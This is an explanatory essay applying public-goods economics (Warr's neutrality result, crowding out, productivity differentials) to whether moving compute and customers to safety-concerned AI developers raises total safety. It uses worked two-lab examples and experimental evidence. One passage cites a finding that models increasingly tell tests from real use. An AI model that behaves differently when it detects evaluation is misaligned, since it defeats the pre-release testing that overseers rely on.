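# Does Shifting Compute and Market Share Toward Safety-Concerned Developers Raise Total AI Safety?

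## What is the case for giving cautious AI developers more compute and customers?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several of their leaders have said that such systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses them, for example to make a biological weapon, or if people lose control of them. The companies differ in how much they worry about this, which has led to the popular idea that AI will be safer if the most worried developers have a larger share of the industry's chips, customers, money and staff, and the least worried have a smaller share.

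Economists have a reason to doubt that giving cautious AI developers more compute and customers would raise total safety. Lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe benefits everybody, including companies that spend nothing on it. Since the 1980s, economists have known that, under certain conditions, moving resources between contributors to a shared benefit leaves the total unchanged, because those who lose resources cut their contributions by exactly as much as those who gain them add. It is far from obvious whether anything like those conditions holds among AI developers.

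A developer is *concerned* if it puts a high value on reducing catastrophic AI risk relative to its other aims, and *unconcerned* if it puts a low value on it. Most real companies fall somewhere in between. *The shift* is a move of compute, customers, money or staff from unconcerned developers to concerned ones. *Compute* is processing power, which developers buy or rent as specialised chips in data centres. They need it to train models and run experiments, and need more to answer customers' requests. A *frontier developer* is a company whose models are among the most capable of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that arise at this frontier, which is one reason the argument is mostly about a few large companies.

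### Who makes the argument

The founding statement of this case is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was started by a group of safety researchers who left OpenAI. *Core views on AI safety* argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers have to test a technique on increasingly large models to learn how it changes with scale. Renting access to someone else's model isn't enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need their own. An institution that puts safety first therefore needs frontier models, the large amounts of compute they require, and the money to pay for it.

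Part of the 2023 argument is now dated, because Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. If that arrangement works, some safety research on frontier models no longer requires owning them. But these evaluators can only check and advise, and they do not decide how a company trains its models. The 2023 argument was also about having an organisation that could quickly put safety research into real systems.

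Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 statement that research with a safety motive might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more powerful, and that after training the first Claude in spring 2022 it had put safety research ahead of public release. In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the statement, Andy Matuschak complained that he found no discussion of how the company's actions would affect other labs, or of the incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face.

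In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a company operating as Anthropic does could leave the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, largely by changing what its competitors do. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He says this happens partly through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in making this case, but CA23 (2026), in a mostly hostile critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

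Amodei also says explicitly that the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. That cruder version does circulate, and Anthropic has published something close to it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, in which the company describes its position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused labs to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, which someone who thinks the careful developers are a large part of why it is coming soon will not accept.

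Scott Alexander made an earlier, independent version of this argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, when asking why people who fear AI do not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. Alexander answered that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which were then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook. A single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and hold back a system until it was confident. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044, but admitted that the dates were made up and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform safety research. Alexander also noted, awkwardly for this argument, that people worried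 about AI safety helped found all three companies, and that the creation of OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind.

### Five premises

These advocates emphasise different things (research access, influence on rivals, a lead that lets a careful company take more time on safety), but anyone who concludes that the shift makes AI safer has to argue something like the following.

1. Concerned developers put more of each extra unit of resources into safety than the developers who would otherwise have had it.
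2. Other developers do not cut their own safety effort in response.
3. The extra capability that the shift produces does not outweigh the extra safety.
4. Rivals do not race harder because they have fallen behind.
5. The concern is real, and it survives growth.

The following sections test these five empirical claims about how companies behave. Whether each claim holds depends a good deal on its exact wording.

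Premise 1 refers to "each extra unit", so it depends on where a developer's additional resources go. A company might devote a tenth of its whole budget to safety and still use the next thousand chips entirely to serve customers. A developer's average record, however good, is therefore only indirect evidence for the premise.

Premise 2 draws on economics, which the example of several farms behind one levee can illustrate. The levee protects every farm whether or not its owner helped to build it, and keeping one field dry takes no protection away from the next. Anything with these two properties is a *public good*, and a farmer who enjoys the protection but leaves the digging to the neighbours is *free-riding*. Each farmer digs until another hour is no longer worth the trouble, given how high the others have already built. The farmers are in *equilibrium* (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician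 John Nash) when none of them could do better by changing their own choice alone. If one farmer then gets a mechanical digger, the levee rises, another hour of anyone else's work is worth less than before, and some of the neighbours stop digging, even if none of them bears any ill will.

Averting an AI catastrophe is a public good in the same sense, because it protects everyone, including developers who did nothing to help. Published safety research is nearly one too. But some safety work also benefits the developer that does it. Anthropic noted in 2023 that techniques for making models more helpful and honest are often commercially valuable, so a developer has a reason to keep funding them whatever its rivals do. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for commercially valuable safety work than for other kinds. If Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, rivals respond to a careful competitor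 by doing more safety work themselves, which is more than premise 2 requires.

Premises 3 and 4 are necessary because extra chips also let a safety-concerned developer build more powerful systems, and a rival that sees itself losing ground may release sooner and test less. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

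As for premise 5, outsiders cannot directly observe how much a company cares about safety, and a company that benefits from appearing careful has a motive to appear so even if it isn't. Sincere founders also take on shareholders, who may not share their concern. Alexander defended the alliance between safety advocates and AI companies, but thought it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic became the kind of company its founders had feared.

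### How resources move

The shift can happen through investment. For example, Alexander reported that most of Anthropic's early $580 million funding round came from people convinced by its safety pitch. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing before it sold shares to the public, puts the total it has raised at $141 billion. Probably no more than a small part of that came from investors whose main motive was safety.

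Chip sales and cloud contracts shift compute directly. The same filing lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google is also a frontier developer, so in that deal Anthropic is paying a rival for compute.

Customers shift resources when they choose one company's model over another's. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 each. Their spending funds compute fairly directly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs equalled 48 percent of its revenue. A government can shift resources in the same way, as a single large buyer. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Because the ceilings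 are equal, these contracts shift little between the four companies, but if the department favoured one, it would shift resources toward that company, whether or not that company was more cautious.

Export controls are the least targeted of these instruments because they sort developers by country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so even while the two countries cooperate on safety. These controls shift compute toward safety-concerned developers only if the developers who lose chips are on the whole less concerned about safety than those who keep them, which needs separate evidence.

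Researchers also choose which developer to work for. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Since a scientist cannot work full-time in two places, DeepMind lost the work that Anthropic gained. It is less clear whether he moved from an unconcerned developer to a concerned one, because Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has talked about pausing near superintelligence so that researchers can analyse the systems in detail.

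The Jumper case also shows a difference between the channels. Senior scientists are scarce, and so are advanced chips in any given year, so one developer's gain is roughly another's loss. The supply of investment is less fixed. A dollar that goes to Anthropic may come out of a rival's funding round, or it may come from someone who would otherwise have bought property. The argument for the shift concerns money that rivals would otherwise have received. When the money is new to the industry, the industry as a whole grows, and unconcerned developers lose nothing to offset whatever extra capability that money buys.

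### Two meanings of "total safety"

People who say the shift would increase total safety may mean that it would raise *total safety effort* or that it would lower *catastrophe probability*. Total safety effort is the compute, money or staff that all developers together devote to reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophe probability is the chance that AI development ends in disaster. It depends on safety effort, but also on how capable the systems are and how fast they arrive, so it can rise even when safety effort increases.

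Suppose the industry has 1,000 units of compute. A concerned developer holds 200 of them and puts 10 percent into safety and 60 percent into capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. An unconcerned developer holds the other 800 and puts 5 percent into safety and 20 percent into capability research, because it uses most of its compute to serve its many existing customers. Suppose 200 units then move from the unconcerned developer to the concerned one, and both keep their percentages. The probability in this example is C / (C + 10S), where C is total capability research and S is total safety effort. The formula is arbitrary, except that it rises with capability research and falls with safety effort.

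| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned developer's compute | 200 | 400 |
| Unconcerned developer's compute | 800 | 600 |
| Total safety effort (S) | 60 | 70 |
| Total capability research (C) | 280 | 360 |
| Catastrophe probability | 32% | 34% |

Premises 1 and 2 both hold here. The concerned developer spends twice as much of each unit on safety, its rival does not lower its own percentage, and total safety effort rises by a sixth. The world still becomes slightly more dangerous, because capability research grows by more than a quarter. If the concerned developer also puts 20 percent into capability research, the industry's capability total stays at 200 units, safety effort rises from 60 to 70 as before, and the probability falls from 25 percent to about 22. Safety spending alone therefore doesn't determine whether the shift is a good idea.

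A similar gap appears outside toy examples. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Meanwhile, capabilities kept improving, and reliable safety testing before release became harder, partly because models could more often tell a test from real use. These findings are evidence of more safety activity, but they are hard to read as evidence of lower risk. Amodei (2026) came to a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

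The economists' result about redistribution covers only total safety effort. If it applied fully to AI, shifting compute and customers to cautious developers would add nothing to total safety effort, and would affect the probability of catastrophe only through capability and speed.

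## Why might the shift leave total safety effort unchanged?

Shifting compute toward concerned developers might leave total safety effort unchanged, even if they put more of each extra unit into safety than unconcerned developers do. Economists once assumed that redistributing income would change the total given to a public good, because people differ in how much of an extra dollar they give. But Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved a result now called *neutrality*: if everyone in a group contributes to a single public good, moving income among them leaves the total unchanged, however much their tastes differ.

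### Warr's proof

In Warr's model, any number of people each divide a fixed income between private goods and a contribution to one public good. Each person cares only about their own private consumption and the total amount of the public good, not who paid for it. They take prices and other people's contributions as given.

1. A contributor keeps giving until the last dollar is worth the same to them in either use. At that point, the value they put on a little more private consumption, relative to a little more of the public good, matches the ratio of the two prices.
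2. That condition involves the person's private consumption, the total of the public good (G) and prices. It does not involve their income. So anyone who knows G and the prices can work out how much a contributor with given tastes spends privately. Call this amount f(G). It can be a different function for each person, which is how the proof allows for different tastes.
3. The rest of the person's income goes to the public good. If a unit of the public good costs one dollar, their contribution is their income minus f(G).
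4. Adding up these equations for the whole group gives G = Y − Σf(G), where Y is the group's total income and Σ means the sum over all its members. Individual incomes have dropped out.
5. G therefore depends on prices and on total income, but not on who has the income. Redistribution doesn't alter total income. It doesn't alter the group's demand for any private good either, so prices stay where they were.

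A contributor's private spending doesn't depend on their income. Two contributors with the same tastes are equally well off even if one earns twice as much, because the richer one gives away the whole difference. If redistribution moves a dollar from one contributor to another, the recipient gives a dollar more and the other gives a dollar less, so total giving stays the same and nobody is better or worse off.

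Warr's result describes the equilibrium, after everyone has also reacted to everyone else. It doesn't describe how people respond to a pay rise when nothing else changes, since most people would then keep some of the money.

### Two labs with 100 units of compute

Take two labs that share 100 units of compute. Lab A is concerned and lab B is less so. Each lab divides its compute between safety and everything else it does, such as training more powerful models and serving customers. If x is the compute a lab keeps for other uses, and S is the total safety effort of both labs, each lab tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

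(1 − a) · ln(x) + a · ln(S)

The logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns, so a lab's tenth unit adds less than its second. The weight a, which measures how much the lab cares about safety, is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

Moving a small amount of compute into safety brings the lab a benefit of a/S per unit and costs it (1 − a)/x per unit. The lab stops when the two are equal, which happens when x = S · (1 − a)/a. For A, this means x = S, so A keeps as much compute for other uses as both labs together put into safety. For B, it means x = 3S. Safety and other uses have to add up to the total compute, W, so W = S + S + 3S. In general:

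S = W / (1 + Σ(1 − a)/a) = 100 / (1 + 1 + 3) = 20

A therefore keeps 20 units for other uses, B keeps 60, and each puts whatever else it has into safety.

| A's compute | B's compute | A's safety effort | B's safety effort | Total safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 35 | 65 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In this example, five units move from B to A, starting from the 30/70 split. If each lab assumed the other would keep putting 10 units into safety, A would add 2.5 units of safety effort and B would cut 1.25, raising the total from 20 to 21.25. Advocates of the shift expect roughly this result. But B now benefits from A's extra effort and cuts further, while A makes up for part of B's cut. Both labs stop adjusting when A provides 15 units and B provides 5, which brings the total back to 20.

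Premise 1 of the case for the shift is true in this example because, if the other lab's effort stays the same, A puts half of an extra unit into safety and B only a quarter. But premise 2, that other developers do not cut their own safety effort in response, is false, so the shift leaves total safety effort unchanged.

The labs' other uses of compute don't change either, with A keeping 20 units and B keeping 60 at every split in the table. In Warr's model this is true of each private good separately, so a fully neutral shift wouldn't increase capability research, as long as each lab treats that research as a private use. That is a strong assumption, because one lab's capability research may endanger or threaten the others.

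### Larger transfers and new money

Warr's argument used calculus and, strictly speaking, applied only to very small transfers. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it to larger ones. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) review the work that followed in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* and point out that the 1986 proof requires only that each contributor chooses the best option it can afford.

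Each lab effectively has its own compute plus whatever safety effort the other provides anyway. For A, that is 30 + 10 = 40 at the 30/70 split and 35 + 5 = 40 at 35/65, where B provides only 5. For B, the sums are 70 + 10 and 65 + 15, which both come to 80. So each lab can still reach the combination of other uses and total safety that it chose before. A does gain some new options, but all of them leave total safety effort below 10 units, and A had already turned down much smaller cuts. Neither lab has a reason to choose a different combination.

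Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also proved that, under weak assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium. Under those assumptions, there is no second equilibrium with more safety effort that the shift could tip the labs into.

Neutrality holds only if no contributor loses more than it was putting into safety. At the 30/70 split, A and B each put in 10 units, so the total stays at 20 only while A holds between 20 and 40 units. Once A holds more than 40, B has no safety effort left to cut. For real developers the limit may be quite tight, since one that puts 5 percent of its compute into safety reaches it after losing 5 percent of its compute.

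Unlike a transfer between labs, new compute from outside the industry raises W. If ten new units arrive, total safety effort rises from 20 to 110/5 = 22, or by 0.2 per new unit. The total is the same whichever lab receives them. If A does, its safety effort rises from 10 to 18 and B's falls from 10 to 4. If B does, its safety effort rises from 10 to 14 and A's falls from 10 to 8.

So in this model, investors who fund a careful developer with money that would otherwise have bought property raise total safety effort, but by no more than if they had funded its less careful rival. Most of their money ends up supporting uses other than safety. When A receives the ten units, B can spend less on safety, so its other uses grow by six units.

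*Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) derives the general formula behind the figure of 0.2. With n contributors, each extra unit of resources raises the total by 1 / (1 − n + Σ1/m), where m is the share of an extra unit that a contributor would give if nobody else reacted. For the two labs, this is 1 / (1 − 2 + 2 + 4) = 0.2. The increase is always smaller than the lowest m in the group, which here is B's 0.25, so one contributor that cares little about safety limits how much extra resources can raise the total, whoever receives them. The increase also shrinks as the group grows. With ten contributors who each have an m of 0.5, an extra unit raises the total by only one eleventh of a unit.

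### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

The two-lab example assumes that there is one public good, that safety efforts add up, that safety costs every lab the same, that every lab involved contributes something, and that a lab benefits from its own safety work only through its effect on the total. AI developers plausibly violate all five assumptions, though some violations matter less than they might seem to.

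AI safety is arguably several public goods, since preventing people from misusing a model to build a weapon takes different work from keeping the model itself under control. Warr acknowledged that his proof did not extend directly to more than one public good, but later economists found that neutrality often still holds if some contributors give to more than one. Faias and colleagues describe a case with three contributors that applies easily to AI. Suppose the first lab works only on misuse, the third works only on control, and the second works on both. If compute moves from the first lab to the third, the first cuts its work on misuse, the second moves some effort from control to misuse, and the third makes up the difference on control. The total effort on each problem stays the same. The largest developers work on both kinds of risk, so having several public goods is probably not enough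 to make the shift raise total safety effort.

The assumption that developers gain nothing from their own safety work is much harder to defend, because some of that work is commercially valuable or attracts recruits. A lab that wants these benefits can't fully replace its own safety work with a rival's, so it won't cut back by as much as the rival adds.

Economists have studied a similar motive in charity, the "warm glow" that donors get from giving. Faias and colleagues report a 1989 result by the economist James Andreoni that redistributing income among such donors raises total giving if and only if the person who gains income is more altruistic than the person who loses it. "More altruistic" here means caring more about the total relative to the pleasure of giving. If unconcerned developers do safety work mainly for commercial reasons, and concerned developers mainly to reduce the risk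 to everyone, an analogous result for AI would imply that the shift raises total safety effort.

The other three assumptions are also doubtful. Some developers may contribute nothing. Safety work may cost one developer less than another, and Cornes and Hartley show that neutrality then no longer holds. Safety may also not depend on the sum of developers' efforts, for example if a single careless company can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. Diminishing returns to safety research don't undermine neutrality, because the result still holds if the level of safety is any increasing function of summed effort.

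Warr's result also assumes that contributors take prices as given, but the largest AI developers buy enough chips that they may well affect the price. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, a paper on contributions by countries, shows that neutrality fails when contributors take account of how their giving changes relative prices, even if the contributors are identical.

The contributors in the model also know how much the others have, whereas a developer often has only a rough idea of its rivals' compute, let alone how much they put into safety. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, study people who know their own income but not anyone else's. They find that a tax that takes a fixed share of each income and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts can raise or lower total contributions, even if the same people go on contributing. So secrecy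 is a reason to doubt that the shift would be exactly neutral, but not to think it would help.

An advocate might object that the model also leaves out the Race to the Top, Amodei's argument that a careful company leads its rivals to become more careful. Faias and colleagues note that if every contributor expects others to give more when it gives more, the total is higher than in the ordinary equilibrium. But redistribution still doesn't change that total, provided that contributors expect others to respond at a constant rate. To argue that the shift raises total safety effort, the advocate therefore has to show that rivals actually respond to a careful developer's growth by doing more safety work, or at least by cutting less than the model predicts.

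### Tests of neutrality

Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, recall that neutrality and its companion results were startling when they appeared, though most graduate courses in public economics now teach them. Few experiments have tested neutrality directly. Ramalingam and Stoddard (2021), in *Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?*, knew of only two that had done so by moving income between people.

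An earlier paper, *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996), compared three-person groups with different levels of income inequality. Group totals fitted the theory, but people with low incomes gave more than it predicted and people with high incomes gave less. Each group's incomes stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test how people react to redistribution.

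Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, redistributed income during the experiment. They put 128 students in Montpellier into groups of four and gave each group 80 tokens a round to divide between private accounts and a shared one. In half of the groups, everyone began with 20 tokens, and in the other half, two members had 15 and two had 25. After ten rounds, some groups switched to the other distribution, while control groups kept theirs. In theory, each student would keep 13 tokens and put the rest in the shared account. Students with 15, 20 and 25 tokens would therefore contribute 2, 7 and 12, for a group total of 28 under either distribution.

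Students gave more than this on average, but the redistribution did not change the totals by a statistically significant amount. In groups that went from equal to unequal incomes, the average contribution fell from 10.1 tokens per person to 9.1. In groups that went the other way, it fell from 8.7 to 8.2. Contributions in the control groups also fell slightly.

Individuals adjusted less than the theory predicted. Those who gained five tokens should have given five more, but on average they gave only 2.5 more in one version of the experiment and 2.7 more in the other. Those who lost five tokens cut their contributions by 4.5 and 3.7, respectively. In the 2009 analysis, the poorer students in the groups that became unequal adjusted significantly more than the richer ones. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* (2013), the journal version, describes this asymmetry as insignificant.

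This is weaker support for neutrality among AI developers than it sounds. Each version of the experiment had only eight groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the totals. More importantly, the payoffs gave every student a reason to keep 13 tokens whatever the others gave, and so to pass on gains and losses in full. That incentive would have produced the same total even without crowding out. In the two-lab example, B cuts its safety effort partly because A has raised its own, and this experiment did not test whether people do that. The game that Chan and colleagues had used was a better test, because a person's best contribution fell by half a token for every token that others gave.

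The Montpellier design does help test the size limit. Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2012), in *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment*, ran nearly the same game with a much larger redistribution, between 20 tokens each and a split of 5, 5, 35 and 35. The poorer students could no longer offset their loss by giving less, so the predicted group total was 28 tokens with equal incomes and 44 with unequal ones. Totals moved in the predicted direction, rising by about 8 tokens when incomes became unequal and falling by about 16 when they became equal. Poor students kept giving a little, although they were predicted to give nothing.

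Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to neutrality. Brunner (1997), in *An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, combined figures on donations to American public radio in 1986 with census data on incomes in 183 localities. Public radio suits such a test because any number of people can listen and each station serves a limited area. If neutrality held across a whole locality, donations would not depend on income inequality there, after controlling for factors such as average income, population and education. On five of the six measures of inequality Brunner tried, donations were significantly higher in more unequal localities.

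The exception was the measure that gives most weight to differences among the very rich. Donors to public radio tend to have high incomes, so Brunner suggests that this measure mostly captures differences between people who already give, which is where theory predicts neutrality. That reading is reasonable, but the estimated effect was still positive, and failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. According to Barbieri and Malueg, other field studies of inequality and giving have variously found that inequality raises contributions, lowers them or makes no clear difference.

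Brunner also tested crowding out by government. In theory, if the government taxes existing donors to fund a dollar of public support, their donations should fall by a dollar, because the support amounts to a transfer from one contributor to another. In the radio data, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by only 7.5 cents, though Brunner warns that this may be an underestimate because some of the support may have been matching grants. Theory would not predict full crowding out in this case anyway, because most taxpayers give nothing to public radio.

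Andreoni found a much higher figure in a 1993 laboratory experiment that Brunner cites. When everyone was free to cut their contribution, private giving fell by 71.5 percent of what the government gave. This is closer to the situation of two labs that both do some safety work, but more than a quarter of the added contribution still remained. Andreoni's subjects were individuals playing for small sums, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test on AI developers.

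## When does the shift change total safety effort?

Neutrality fails if some developers do no safety work, if safety work costs one developer less than another, or if developers get something from their own safety work besides a safer world. All three are probably true of the AI industry to some degree. Under each condition, the shift can lower total safety effort as well as raise it, so these conditions don't necessarily strengthen the case for the shift.

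### Labs that do no safety work

In the two-lab example, total safety effort stays at 20 units only while lab A, the safety-concerned lab, holds between 20 and 40 of the 100 units of compute. Above 40, only A contributes. Because A places a weight of 0.5 on safety, it devotes half its compute to safety, so each further unit that moves from B to A adds half a unit to the total.

When A holds less than 20 units of compute, B spends a quarter of its compute on safety and A spends none, even though A cares more about safety. A lab with A's preferences wants at least as much compute for other uses as the whole industry puts into safety, and B's safety work alone uses more compute than A has. Moving a unit from B to A therefore reduces total safety effort by a quarter of a unit.

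| A's compute | B's compute | A's safety effort | B's safety effort | Total safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Total safety effort falls from 25 to 20 as A grows from zero to 20 units, and A must hold more than half of the industry's compute before the total exceeds 25. Helping a careful lab grow from 5 units to 15 at the careless lab's expense slightly reduces total safety effort.

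Part of the reason is concentration. If two labs with B's weak concern hold 50 units each, their combined safety effort is 14.3 units, because each relies partly on the other. If they merge, it rises to 25. Moving compute from a large, less concerned lab to a small, more concerned one therefore puts more of it under a lab that cares about safety but also splits it up, and at first the splitting has the larger effect. A's break-even share is B's weight on safety divided by A's, here 0.25/0.5, or half of the compute. A would need a smaller share if the two labs differed more in their concern.

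Economists noticed early that concentration matters. In 1986, *On the private provision of public goods* pointed out that large redistributions change the total by changing who contributes. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* lists as one of that paper's surprises that making incomes more equal can reduce the amount of the public good. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) went further and proved that society can raise its welfare by creating enough inequality that only the rich contribute.

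Eduardo Ley's 1996 survey, also called *On the private provision of public goods*, explains why. Suppose two people have the same tastes, the poorer is just about to stop giving, and a dollar moves from the poorer to the richer, who gives away 50 cents and keeps the rest. Both uses are worth the same to a contributor at the margin, so the richer person gains a full dollar's worth. The poorer person loses a dollar of private spending but gains 50 cents' worth of public good, for a net loss of only 50 cents' worth. The argument fails if people can't substitute between private and public goods at all, or if social welfare depends only on whoever is worst off. It supports concentration as such, because it doesn't require the richer person to care more about the public good. An advocate of concerned developers may not want to rely on it, since it would apply just as well to concentrating compute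 in a single careless company.

### Can the labs that lose compute also gain?

Redistribution can benefit even those who give up resources. *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 2000) explores cases in which contributors and non-contributors all end up better off. Suppose A holds 40 units of compute and three labs with B's preferences hold 50 each. Only A contributes to safety, and it contributes 20 units. If each of the other three labs gives A one unit, A puts 1.5 of the three units it receives into safety. Each unconcerned lab loses 2 percent of its compute, but total safety effort rises by 7.5 percent, which leaves a lab with B's preferences better off.

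A single unconcerned lab would never find it worthwhile to transfer compute to a safety-concerned one. It would have to supply the whole transfer, and a non-contributor by definition values a unit of safety at less than a unit of its own compute. Even if there were three such labs, each would prefer that the other two supplied the compute. Faias and colleagues note that these transfers require collective action and become easier to justify as the number of non-contributors grows. One example would be a tax on all large developers that funded safety research at the most willing one. The argument also assumes that developers don't mind strengthening a competitor, but real developers do.

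Moving compute between two developers that do no safety work does not change total safety effort. A small concerned lab can therefore gain compute from such developers for quite some time before it does any safety work itself.

Cornes and Hartley explain when that changes using a contributor's *dropout value*, the level of total provision at which it stops giving. In the two-lab example, this equals a lab's compute multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is its weight on safety. A has 10 units of compute and a dropout value of 10. B has the other 90 units and a dropout value of 30, so B provides all the safety effort. A lab a tenth the size of its rival needs a ratio a/(1 − a) ten times as high to have the same dropout value. Buchholz and Sandler discuss an idea they trace to Olson (1965), that the rich members of a group are in a sense "exploited" because they contribute more than the poor. In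 that sense, the careful lab, A, would be exploiting the careless one, B.

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the model predicts the fraction of people who contribute will shrink to zero as the economy grows. He took this as evidence against the model, which he thought failed to fit even the broadest facts about charity. In later work, he named National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as cases it was unlikely to describe. This objection has less force for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, but AI also has small contributors that the model predicts would contribute nothing.

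In the two-lab example, once B has dropped out, further transfers to A always raise total safety effort. Faias and colleagues report that when there are several private goods, a transfer from non-contributors to contributors can change relative prices, so the total may rise or fall. For example, if a concerned lab spends its gains on chips that its rival would not have bought, chips become more expensive, and so does safety research that runs on them. This seems more likely to reduce the benefit of the shift than to reverse it, but the theory doesn't rule out a reversal.

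### When one lab is better at safety work

So far, a unit of compute has produced the same amount of safety in either lab. Suppose instead that a lab needs c units of compute to produce one unit of safety, and let S count what the labs produce rather than what they spend. The same steps as in the base example then give:

S = Σ(w/c) / (1 + Σ(1 − a)/a)

Here w is a lab's compute. For labs A and B, the denominator is still 5. If A's cost is 0.5 and B's is 1, the formula becomes (2 × A's compute + B's compute)/5, so each unit that moves from B to A adds 0.2 to the total. When A grows from 15 units to 20, its safety output rises from 7 to 16, B's falls from 16 to 8, and the total rises from 23 to 24.

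If B is the one with half the cost, each unit that moves to A lowers total safety effort by 0.2. When A grows from 40 units to 50, the total falls from 32 to 30, even though A is just as concerned and spends more on safety.

These rates apply only while both labs contribute, which they do when A holds between about 11 and 25 units in the first case and between about 33 and 57 in the second. A's break-even share also depends on which lab is better at safety work. If A is twice as good, it needs only a quarter of the compute, instead of half, to raise the total above what B would produce alone. If B is twice as good, no share is enough, because B would produce 50 units of safety with all of the compute and A would need all of it to match that.

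Cornes and Hartley prove the general rule that total contributions rise when resources move from a less efficient contributor to a more efficient one, as long as both keep contributing. Every contributor is then better off, including the one that gave up resources. In the first case above, B loses five units of compute but cuts its safety work by eight, so it has three more units for other uses and the industry is safer.

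Ley, in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, calls this the Rotten Spouse Theorem, because Kai Konrad and Kjell Erik Lommerud first proved it for households. Even an entirely selfish spouse gains by giving income to a partner who is better at producing what they share. Buchholz and Konrad (1995), in *Strategic Transfers and Private Provision of Public-Goods*, found that the less productive of two agents has a reason to make large unconditional gifts to the other, and that the usual outcome is full specialisation. The same happens in the two-lab example. If safety work costs A half as much as it costs B, and A starts with 15 units, B does best by giving A another ten, after which A does all the safety work.

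AI companies don't seem to give compute to rivals who are better at safety. Google supplies Anthropic with a great deal of compute, but charges for it. This may be because no developer believes a rival is much better at safety work, but it is more likely because developers compete for customers, which the model leaves out. A company that gave away compute would lose business as well as chips.

### Is it worth being good at safety?

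In the model, a developer can have an incentive not to improve its safety methods. Suppose that at the 30/70 split, A improves its methods so that each unit of safety takes 0.8 units of resources instead of 1. A then produces 16 units of safety instead of 10, but B produces 5.5 instead of 10, so the total rises by only 1.5. A also has 17.2 units of resources left for other uses instead of 20. By its own standards, A is worse off after improving, while B is better off. *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials* (Ihori, 1996) similarly found that a country that is highly productive at providing a shared good does not necessarily enjoy high welfare.

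In *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, Buchholz and Konrad (1994) argue that a country may choose an expensive way to cut emissions even when it could adopt a cheaper one at no extra cost, because this commits it to cutting little and leads other countries to cut more. Similarly, an AI company could avoid building a competent safety team so that rivals know they can't rely on the company for safety work. A company that neglects safety usually has simpler reasons, such as wanting its researchers to work on something else, but this incentive also favors neglect.

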